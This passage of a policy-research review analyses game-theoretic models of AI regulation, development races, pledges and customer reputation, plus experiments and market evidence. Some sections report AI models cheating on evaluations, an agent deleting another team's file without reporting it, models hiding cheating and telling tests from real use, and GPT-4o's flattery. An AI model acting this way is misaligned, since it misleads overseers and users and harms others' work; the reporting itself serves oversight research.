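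Users can also discipline a regulator. In a second version of their model, Alalawi and colleagues make regulators' reputations public, and users adopt a product only if its regulator has a good one. A regulator that shirks then loses its funding, because the funding depends on adoption. Safety, adoption and enforcement are stable together if

c_R < b_R and c_P < u.

No bounty is necessary. In the simulations, with funding of 4, the arrangement works when enforcement costs 0.5 and fails when it costs 5. At the higher cost, discerning users can leave themselves worse off by rejecting an unregulated product that is unsafe but still slightly better than none, which lowers adoption.

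These users can't adopt blindly. If they could, free-riding would be a problem here too, and a regulator would keep enforcing only while

share of discerning users > c_R / b_R,

which is 12.5% when enforcement costs 0.5 and 50% when it costs 2. Cheap enforcement therefore needs few discerning users.

Users also have to learn which regulators do their job. Balabanova and colleagues give this task to commentators in their second model, where the media investigate regulators instead of developers. Four populations take part, and a state with honest investigation, adoption, safe development and real regulation is stable if three conditions hold:

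- c_R < b_R: effective regulation costs the regulator less than it receives when a user adopts.
- c_P < u: safety costs the developer less than the penalty for unsafe development.
- c_I < p_w(b_I + c_w): investigating pays for the commentator, which is the same condition as in their first model.

When journalists investigate developers directly, safety has to cost less than the developer's whole revenue from adoption. When they investigate regulators, it has to cost less than the penalty. These limits are 4 and 1.5 with the values that Balabanova and colleagues use. Reporting on regulators therefore supports safety only if the law sets a high enough penalty. If the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety and unsafe products still benefit users, another stable state is possible in which journalists investigate, regulators enforce, users adopt, and every developer is unsafe and pays the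 penalty.

Language models provide some early evidence on whether players would behave this way. Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?*, had them play the game of users, developers and regulators. The models trusted and cooperated less than evolutionary theory predicts. Rewarding regulators worked when users trusted fully, but conditional trust could make matters worse, whereas Alalawi and colleagues found the opposite when enforcement was cheap. Results also differed between language models. As in the test by Balabanova and colleagues, the models used are now outdated, so the findings are weak evidence of how current AI agents would play, and weaker evidence of how companies and governments would.

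### Penalties when customers come back

Bashir and colleagues leave out the regulator's motives. In their model of repeated use, an unsafe developer automatically loses v whenever a user adopts its product. This makes it possible to see how much a penalty adds to what customers already do. A user and a developer meet for r rounds. Users follow one of five strategies. Besides blind adopters and refusers, there are three kinds of user who check:

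- A tit-for-tat user adopts in the first round and checks every time. After that, it adopts only if the developer was safe in the previous round.
- A trusting user plays tit-for-tat until it has seen three safe rounds in a row, then keeps adopting and checks one time in four.
- A distrusting user plays tit-for-tat until it has seen three unsafe rounds in a row, then stops adopting and checks one time in four in case the developer has improved.

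In the standard case, adoption earns the developer b_c = 4, safety costs it c = 0.5, and v is 0.1. A safe product is worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one costs the user 0.8. If each check costs 0.5 and the relationship lasts ten rounds, the average earnings per round are:

| User | User earns if the product is safe | User earns if it is unsafe | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
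| Blind adopter | 4 | −0.80 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Refuser | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.5 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Trusting | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Distrusting | 3.5 | −0.32 | 3.5 | 0.39 |

Against blind adopters, a safe developer earns b_c − c and an unsafe one b_c − v, so safety pays only if v > c. Against tit-for-tat users, an unsafe developer makes one sale in r rounds and averages (b_c − v)/r. Safety then pays if

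c < b_c(1 − 1/r) + v/r.

Without any penalty, the condition becomes c < b_c(1 − 1/r). The longer the relationship, the more a developer would lose by being unsafe:

| Rounds | Highest safety cost worth paying without a penalty | With a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

In the paper's prose, longer customer relationships make unsafe development more attractive, but in its formula they make it less attractive. A penalty therefore matters most for products that people buy once and for customers who don't check. Where customers return and check, the prospect of losing them provides nearly all the deterrence.

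A penalty smaller than the cost of safety still helps, because fewer users then have to check. Raising the penalty v from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the share of users who must check from 11% to 3%, if the rest adopt without checking.

Bashir and colleagues find three simple states in which the market can settle for good:

| State | Stable if |
|---|---|
| Unsafe products, no adoption | unsafe products leave users worse off than no product |
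| Unsafe products, full adoption | unsafe products still benefit users, and v < c |
| Safe products, full adoption | v > c |

If v > c and unsafe products harm users, the first and third states are both stable. A strict penalty can preserve a safe market, but it can't by itself revive a market where nobody adopts. A developer without customers pays no penalty, so it has no reason to become safe.

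The cost of checking does not appear in these conditions, but it affects which state a market reaches. The payoffs show when one of the three kinds of checking user does better than both refusers and blind adopters:

| Cost of each check | Checking is the best choice when the share of safe developers is |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% to 93% |
| 0.5 | 8% to 49% |
| 1 | 16% to 20% |

This helps explain why, in the simulations described earlier, safety lasted only when the cost of checking was low. At a cost of 1, users have almost no reason to check in any market.

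Bashir and colleagues conclude that regulation alone is not enough to make AI safe and widely adopted. They say the penalty must exceed the cost of safety and users must be able to afford checks at least occasionally. Their simulations of finite populations partly contradict this. When the penalty was 1, twice the cost of safety, blind adopters and safe developers came to dominate even where checking was expensive. Affordable checking seems to matter mainly if the penalty is too low or the market starts in a bad state.

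### Capture, mistakes and the cost of enforcement

A developer might win over its regulator instead of obeying it. At a risk of 0.6 in the baseline race, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival earns about 10 more per round than a safe one would. This gain is ten times the cost of safety, and the developer could offer the regulator a share of it. Bova and colleagues do not model such capture, but they warn that a large enough prize could outweigh any payment from the government. They also note that regulators and companies draw on the same experts, who may come to share a self-serving view of the risks. A captured regulator can be worse than none if its approval persuades governments that they need not act.

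Bova and colleagues think a market of many private regulators would be harder to capture than a single public body, since a company would have to win over most of them. But they also expect companies to pay more to regulators likely to evaluate them favourably. If companies can choose their regulator, lenient regulators could attract more business, and a company might need to find only one. Having the government assign regulators would reduce this danger.

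Regulators also make mistakes. In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, an enforcing regulator catches every unsafe developer and never punishes a safe one. If it sometimes errs in both directions, safety pays only if

penalty × (share of unsafe developers caught − share of safe developers wrongly punished) > cost of safety.

With a penalty of 1.5 and a safety cost of 0.5, the share of unsafe developers punished must exceed the share of safe developers punished by more than 33 percentage points. A regulator that punished 60% of unsafe developers and 30% of safe ones would fail. Bounties could make this worse by giving regulators a reason to exaggerate what they find.

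A regulator can make up for missed offenders by raising the fine, but only up to what a developer owns. In the baseline race at a risk of 0.6, copying favours safety if the expected penalty is about 20 a round. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to be about 200, which is more than an unsafe developer earns even if it wins the race. If the regulator took everything an offender had earned, it would need to catch at least 44% of unsafe developers. If it stopped them before the finish, so that a competitor won the prize, it would need to catch only about a quarter. In a short race, a regulator that can halt unsafe work early therefore needs to catch fewer offenders than one that collects fines afterwards.

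Enforcement also has to remain affordable. Evaluating advanced systems takes computing hardware and specialists, and regulators compete for both with the companies they oversee. Alalawi and colleagues recommend public investment in this capacity, subsidies for organisations that make regulation more effective, and a register of AI models so that users can tell which evaluation belongs to which system. If regulators are funded through adoption, for example by a tax on sales, a regulator that shirks also gains from the sale of unsafe products unless users can recognise that it is shirking.

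Bounties look cheaper than vigilant incentives because the government pays nothing when nobody gets caught, while vigilant incentives cost money even when every company is safe. To keep these payments low, Bova and colleagues suggest combining vigilant incentives with pledges that private regulators would enforce. These regulators would catch more pledge-breakers than competitors could, which would address one weakness of the pledge model. Government targets would still have to cover harm to outsiders, because companies have no reason to include it in their pledges.

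All of this assumes that the regulator has authority over every competitor. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may relocate to avoid burdensome rules, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that governments may avoid imposing rules that would put them behind an economic rival. A developer outside the regulator's authority keeps its entire speed advantage over regulated competitors.

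## The view that racing defeats reputation and pledges

When the first developer to finish takes nearly everything, speed can be worth more than reputation. In the short version of the baseline race, the prize is so large that an unsafe developer can lose every customer and still come out ahead. The race's payoffs imply that racing defeats both reputation and pledges if customers have no influence over the prize and a developer that breaks its pledge can win before anyone notices. The research that introduced the race recommends pledges, so this view is not its conclusion.

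### What exposure and punishment cost a fast developer

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, keep the baseline race's chance of exposure, which costs an unsafe developer that round's sales. With the standard values, their payoffs imply these thresholds for developers that are always safe:

| Chance of exposure in each round | Short race: copying favours safety above a risk of | Long race: copying favours safety above a risk of |
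|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.76 | 0 |

A 50% chance of exposure is enough to make safety spread in the long race, even if unsafe development never causes a disaster. But in the short race, even certain exposure hardly changes the threshold.

Speed also weakens pledges, because a real cheat might stay hidden for longer than the one round the pledge model allows. If the rival notices only after 37 rounds and then uses the less burdensome form of punishment, the pledge-breaker still wins. Even if an outside institution slows the cheat and leaves the honest developer at full speed, the cheat wins if it stays hidden for more than 50 rounds. The same pressure can undo public promises, and some companies have cited their rivals when loosening theirs.

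A race between countries would be even harder to restrain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, governments increasingly treat AI development as economically and strategically important. Neither customers nor a national regulator could do much about a foreign competitor that sells nothing in their market.

### Copying without a race

The models that support reputation omit this problem. In the media model of Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, a developer's earnings depend only on its own strategy and the mix of users. If half of users check and half adopt blindly, a safe developer earns 0.28 and an unsafe one 0.22, whether 10% or 90% of the other developers are safe. In the short race, by contrast, a safe developer loses almost everything if its rival is unsafe. The repeated-use model of Bashir and colleagues also leaves out other developers' effect on earnings, which depend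 only on the users, the length of the relationship and the penalty.

Developers in these models copy one another, but there is no prize for finishing first. Adding one would make safety harder to sustain. Users who reject an unsafe product also can't buy a safe one instead, so a careful developer gains nothing from a rival's scandal. Safety would be easier to sustain if users could switch.

The prize wouldn't have to be large to matter. In the media model, safety can be worthwhile for a developer only if it costs no more than 0.32 per encounter, and direct safety work already costs 0.10. If being slower cost a safe developer another 0.22, or just over half the revenue from one sale, no amount of checking could make safety worthwhile.

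Han, Leibo and colleagues themselves pointed out this gap in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (March 2026). They write that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races and neglect users' trust, and they leave open how a public scandal would change developers' incentives in a race. Later models treat the race and the market separately. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a race in which developers share the danger. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies a model provider and the firms that build on its product, which compete in an ordinary market. No known 2026 model combines a race prize with a reputation among customers.

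A simple extension of the baseline race gives a rough idea of what such a model might show. Suppose that an unsafe developer finishes first, but some buyers wait for the safe one, which thereby gets a share ℓ of the prize. If both developers are unsafe, buyers have no alternative and the two split the prize as before. With a large prize, copying favours safety if

ℓ > (3s(1 − p_r) − 1) / (2 + 2s(1 − p_r)).

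For s = 1.5, the required share is 45% at a risk of 0.4, 25% at 0.6 and 12% at 0.7. Reputation could therefore decide even a short race if enough of the prize came from sales to patient buyers, but not if the prize were something buyers don't control, such as a lasting technical lead.

### People in a race

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han released *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which tests how people behave when they have to trade off speed against safety. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment.

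Participants played in anonymous pairs, each in the role of a company in a technological race. In each round, both simultaneously chose either a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them 1.5. They then saw each other's choice and both players' progress. Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 0.2 probability of ending after the fifth and every later round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

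The player who had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. Players earned little from each round: 1 point each if both played safe, 2 each if both played unsafe, and 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one if their choices differed. Only a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

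These rules make a little cheating very tempting. In a nine-round race, a player who moves unsafely once against an always-safe rival wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that one move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 from a tie between two safe players.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and their results supported neither. They expected more safe play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but about 56% of moves were unsafe in both groups. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but found no link.

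They added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. Its members made unsafe moves 64% of the time, significantly more than the other groups. But this group played in a later wave, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics, so it is uncertain how much the level of risk mattered.

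The main findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. An unsafe move by the rival was the best predictor of an unsafe move in the next round. In a regression that also includes the player's own last move and position, an unsafe move by the rival was associated with about 2.4 times the odds of an unsafe response. A player with a 50% chance of moving unsafely after a safe move by the rival would have a 70% chance after an unsafe one. The link is weaker (p = 0.057) in the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be less safe than others throughout.

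The evidence that falling behind makes players act unsafely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In that simpler regression, players who were behind were not clearly more likely to move unsafely. In the most detailed regression they were, but only after a round in which both players had moved safely. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the regression leaves out each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates are reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to move unsafely again. All these regressions explain little of the variation in what people did.

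How people play for a £2 prize is also weak evidence of how a company would act with billions at stake. Larger stakes could make people more careful or more reckless. Participants represented companies but had no employees, customers or regulators to answer to, and a setback harmed nobody else. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't measure how much unsafe play the race caused. It also included no pledges or press, so it doesn't test whether racing would overcome either.

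### A model with four strategies

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of 100 players who copy one another under the Fermi rule. It has four strategies:

- Always Safe makes only safe moves.
- Always Unsafe makes only unsafe moves.
- Conditionally Safe opens with a safe move and then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe opens with an unsafe move and then copies the rival's last move.

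When players respond strongly to differences in payoff (β = 2), a different strategy prevails in each group. The predictions below come from *Humans Are More Diverse*, which reconstructs the model, and the observed rates cover the second round onwards:

| Maximum risk | Most common strategy in the model | Predicted unsafe moves | Observed unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe | 99.2% | 64% |
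| 60% | Conditionally Antisocial Safe | 98.0% | 56% |
| 90% | Conditionally Safe | 1.9% | 56% |

Unsafe play stays near its maximum at 60% because two players who open unsafely and then copy each other never stop playing unsafely. Always Safe isn't stable in any group, since a single unsafe move beats it.

Conditionally Safe does well at 90% partly because the developer that finishes second risks no setback. Against Always Unsafe, it falls half a step behind in the first round, then matches every move and finishes second. It earns 16.6 points over nine rounds, while two Always Unsafe players expect only 6.8 each. This advantage would shrink or disappear if a disaster also hurt the developer in second place.

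People did not show anything close to the predicted drop from 98% to 2%. The model fits their behavior better with a mutation rate of 5% and β = 0.01, at which a player copies someone who earns 50 points more only 62% of the time. It then reproduces the higher rate at 10% and the small difference between the other two groups. This is a weak test because the fit involves only three numbers and so much randomness keeps all four strategies in use. None of the strategies depends on the player's position, so the model also can't be used to confirm that falling behind leads to unsafe moves.

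### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a team that included Fernández Domingos and Han released *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play this race as a two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe moves was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 56% for people. Google's three models were the least safe, with rates from 73% for Gemini-3-Flash to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

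Five of the models also have published rates for each level of risk over whole races:

| Model | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option in nearly every decision at 10% and in almost none at 90%, much as the evolutionary model predicts for strong selection.

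Players with similar averages can behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human rate, but the rival's last move contributes only 7% of the weight in a statistical model that predicts its choices, compared with 48% for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. The team also sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

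Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so these figures don't isolate the effect of competition.

Instructions had a much larger effect. When the prompt described the company's executive as highly tolerant of risk instead of highly averse to it, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. The payoffs of a race alone therefore don't determine how these systems play.

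The AI players may not always understand the game. In a separate check, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. That model was not one of the seven players, so the check doesn't show how well they understood the game. Five of the seven are small or fast versions rather than their makers' strongest systems, and newer models have since appeared. The results are better evidence of how much AI players differ than of what a current AI agent would advise a company to do.

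### Unequal developers and networks

In the baseline race, every developer competes with every other. Cimpeanu and colleagues instead place developers on a network, where each races against and copies only its neighbours. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, as on a grid, the results hardly change. If a few developers have many neighbours and most have few, unsafe development becomes much less common in the dilemma zone, though it doesn't disappear.

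The payoffs suggest why the network helps. Each developer in this model adds up its earnings from all its races, so hubs earn the most and their neighbours tend to copy them. At a risk of 0.6, a safe hub whose 50 neighbours have all copied it earns 50 × 51 = 2,550 a round. An unsafe hub in the same position earns 50 × 30.8 = 1,540, because its imitators race against it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, the benefit of the network mostly disappears.

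Hubs would also be an efficient target for regulation. In a short race, making the best-connected developers permanently safe sharply reduces unsafe development. In a long race, one permanently safe developer at the largest hub (0.1% of the population) is enough to make everyone safe in most simulations. This can also suppress risk-taking that would have benefited the developers as a group.

Developers here differ in how many rivals they have, but they all work equally fast, so the results don't show what happens when one company has a large technical lead. Hubs might exist among firms that each compete in several markets. But if a handful of companies all compete to build the most advanced models, each faces the same rivals, and the network looks more like the baseline race.

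### Whether restraint can spread

Although people answer unsafe moves with unsafe moves, Fernández Domingos and Han observed that participants were also more likely to switch to safe play after their rival had moved safely. They suggest that transparency, monitoring and credible commitments could interrupt a spiral of unsafe responses. Developers who could see one another's precautions might copy them.

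In the experiment, however, this response was too weak to protect a safe player. The estimated link and the average rate of unsafe play imply that participants moved unsafely about 67% of the time after a rival's unsafe move and 46% of the time after a safe one. A player who was always safe would therefore have faced an unsafe move in almost half of the rounds. If each choice were independent, fewer than 1 in 100 rivals would have played safely for nine rounds, and a single unsafe move was enough to take the prize from an always-safe player. Visible safety would help more if winning required a larger lead, or if developers could agree to stay safe together.

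A shared danger could give developers a stronger reason for restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed rate g. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the baseline race, by contrast, a disaster wipes out only the unsafe developer's gains.

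A firm's profit in this model grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. If both advance together at full speed, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. If both keep pace with safety research, it grows at g(α − β), but there is no risk. In the simplest case, the chance of disaster per year is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Two firms that start level with safety research then earn more from keeping pace with it if

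λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

If racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety research advances at half its full speed, the firms are better off with restraint once the danger exceeds 5% a year. As in the dilemma zone, they may still race when restraint would be better for both. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is stable when the danger is low, that both racing and restraint are stable when it is intermediate, and that racing can't continue indefinitely when it is high. This result doesn't require customers, pledges or regulators.

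The danger depends on the more capable firm, so only the leader can reduce it by pausing. This gives the leader the most reason to slow down. A firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up.

Restraint in this model also requires firms to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh test a version in which a new capability stays hidden, and brings neither profit nor danger, until the firm deploys it after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

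## Whether buyers and the press penalise unsafe developers

Customers could restrain developers even without an agreement between rivals, but only if unsafe developers lose enough business. In the media model of Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, safety costs 0.10 and a sale brings in 0.40, so an unsafe developer must lose at least a quarter of its potential sales for safety to be the more profitable choice. If skipping precautions saved a company only 5% of its revenue, losing just over 5% of sales would be enough. Whether real customers impose losses of this size depends on how many of them look into safety, how accurate and easy to find the information is, and whether they act on it.

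### The boycott of ChatGPT

On 28 February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of War. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that the deal was worth up to $200 million and that OpenAI took the place of Anthropic, which had refused to partner with the department. Many users announced that they were leaving ChatGPT for Claude, Anthropic's assistant.

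*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day, one-star reviews rose 775%, and Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store.

Use of ChatGPT changed far less. The number of Americans using the app fell 13% on the Saturday of the announcement, but it was only 2% lower than a week earlier, so much of the drop was probably a normal weekend dip. Downloads also fell 13% that day, undoing a 14% rise the day before. Worldwide, daily users rose 3% on the following Monday. Few people uninstall an app on an ordinary day, so uninstalls can almost quadruple with little effect on use.

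If the whole 2% left permanently because of the deal, the loss would justify precautions costing about 2% of US revenue, a small fraction of the figure in the media model. The QuitGPT campaign's signatures suggest a similar scale. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that the campaign claimed 2.5 million. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so the signatories would be less than 0.4% of all users even if they were all real and all quit.

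Some of the effect lasted. ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and still 132% higher in April, according to Sensor Tower figures cited in Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). TechRadar (2026) reports that Claude's share of the visits chatbots send to other websites more than doubled in March, to 2.91%, and fell only slightly in April, to 2.66%.

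Most paying ChatGPT customers kept their subscriptions. YipitData used e-mailed receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of the 40,857 who had paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribers, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who had also paid for Claude. The second group was under 6% of the sample, so its extra cancellations amount to less than 0.5% of all subscribers in the sample. The comparison can't show how many people in either group left because of the boycott, and the panel may miss some cancellations.

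ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market was already falling before OpenAI announced the deal. It dropped from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to Fortune (2026), while Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok gained. Claude rose from 124th place in the App Store in late January to the twenties by 22 February, so most of its climb also came before the announcement. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the boycott's effect.

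People joined the boycott because they objected to military use, not because the product was unsafe. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) adds that some cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a political group supporting Donald Trump. The boycott is good evidence that a controversy can drive some customers away within days, but weak evidence that a failed safety test would.

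Users can easily move to a competitor they already know, which the media model doesn't allow. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed users of AI chat assistants and found that 170 active users had used an average of 2.83 platforms each, and only 17.6% had used just one. But someone who uses three assistants can also complain about one and keep using it for some tasks.

### When customers want less caution

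Customer pressure doesn't always favour safety, but it can when users notice a fault themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, which became excessively flattering. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users found the model unusable and that OpenAI withdrew the update after a week.

Four months later, users pushed in the opposite direction, protesting when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses what the protesters wrote. They had spent a lot of time fitting GPT-4o into their work, and they found its successor less creative and less pleasant to work with. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version with a personality closer to GPT-4o's, and said that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental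 health.

The protests delayed the model's retirement by about six months. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records that OpenAI permanently withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice and despite a second dispute.

Users may like an assistant that flatters them even if it misleads them, so accurate reports about it may not put them off. A developer that removed the flattery could lose customers to one that kept it.

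### Concern about the industry

Many Americans say they are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the US public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

Neither figure estimates the share of checking users. Someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast has no obvious supplier to switch to. Distrust that falls equally on every company does not change the difference between safe and unsafe developers, and it could even work against safety by turning customers into refusers, who do not reward careful developers.

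Investors have the same difficulty. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% thought they had the expertise in-house, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and the survey recorded opinions about financial success, not actual investment decisions.

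### Test results that anyone can read

Looking up a developer's safety record is becoming easier. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a free public record of its own tests. The tracker covers 78 models and 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

One benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The score is the average share of runs with cheating across 25 such scenarios. The results below combine the tracker's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато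 менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report:

| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

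Each scenario is worth four percentage points, so a single scenario could account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models, but not for the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

A company's name is only a rough guide to these scores. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, but Google's three models range from 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). A buyer who chose Gemini 3.8 Flash because Gemini 4 Neon had done fairly well would get an agent that cheats almost eight times as often. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation, so part of the difference may be due to progress over time rather than less care with some products.

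If buyers judge a company by its best AI product, it can skimp on safety in its other products without losing customers. A single scandal reduces sales of all its products if buyers judge it by its worst one, which is a stronger deterrent than the one in the media model. Rating each product separately prevents a company from relying on the reputation of its best one, but also lets it confine the damage from a scandal to one product.

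Reputations can also go out of date within months. In July 2026, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives the rates in AISI's cybersecurity tests. Three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of attempts, and two Anthropic models in 7.8% and 9.1%. In Gray Swan's December results, OpenAI's newest models do better than Anthropic's. AISI and Gray Swan tested different models on different tasks, so neither ranking refutes the other, but a buyer who had formed an opinion of the two companies in July might have reversed it in December.

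The accuracy of such ratings is harder to establish. In the media model, developers can't gain from being safe if reports are right less than 62.5% of the time, but the accuracy of test scores is unknown until someone compares them with how AI models behave in real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests can miss dangerous capabilities. These errors mostly make a product look safer than it is. AISI also found that models did not always disclose cheating when asked, and that reading their reasoning did not reveal every case.

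Press coverage here does more to spread the results than to make them more accurate. Faisal and InternetUA both published Gray Swan's results on 3 December, so a reader who saw both reports would have the findings of only one investigation, and any mistake in the tests would appear in both.

Users can check a free rating in the time it takes to look it up. If checking were completely free and the media model's other values stayed the same, an average of 95% of developers would be safe over the model's cycle, instead of 82%. This assumes that users know the rating exists and that it covers the risks they care about. Somebody also has to pay for the testing. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes to people who try to break models' safeguards, and no ordinary customer could fund that before choosing a chatbot.

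### Businesses that build on a model

Some customers have more at stake than an individual user and see more of what goes wrong. A travel agency, for example, will hear about it if the chatbot on its website gives a client bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Nikita Tsoy uses this example in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026) to introduce a market in which companies invest in safety simply to make a profit. In the model, which isn't evolutionary, each company works out its most profitable choice given what the others will do.

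One provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, and finally how much to produce. Accidents cost the firms money through lost reputation or penalties, but cost the provider nothing directly. A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

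a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the provider's safety data and k is the firm's own. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data are less useful for a firm's specific task than the firm's own data. b sets the cost of accidents when there is little safety data, β sets how quickly more data reduce that cost, and a is the cost that remains however much data there is.

Competition makes firms invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it produces more and takes sales from its rivals. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they only move from one company to another. If firms add some safety data of their own, the formulas in the paper imply that each ends up with more than the industry optimum by a factor of

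((2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ))^(1/(1 + β)),

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. For γ = 0.5 and β = 1, this gives:

| Competing firms | Safety data per firm, compared with the industry optimum | Safety data per firm, compared with a market of two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% more | the same |
| 5 | 53% more | 17% less |
| 10 | 100% more | 33% less |

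The last column shows why more competition doesn't always bring more safety. Extra rivals shrink each firm's sales, and a smaller firm gains less from reducing its accidents. A safety level above the industry optimum can also still be too low for society. With five firms, it is about 3% below the level that would maximise the sum of profits and consumers' gains from trade, and that measure doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers.

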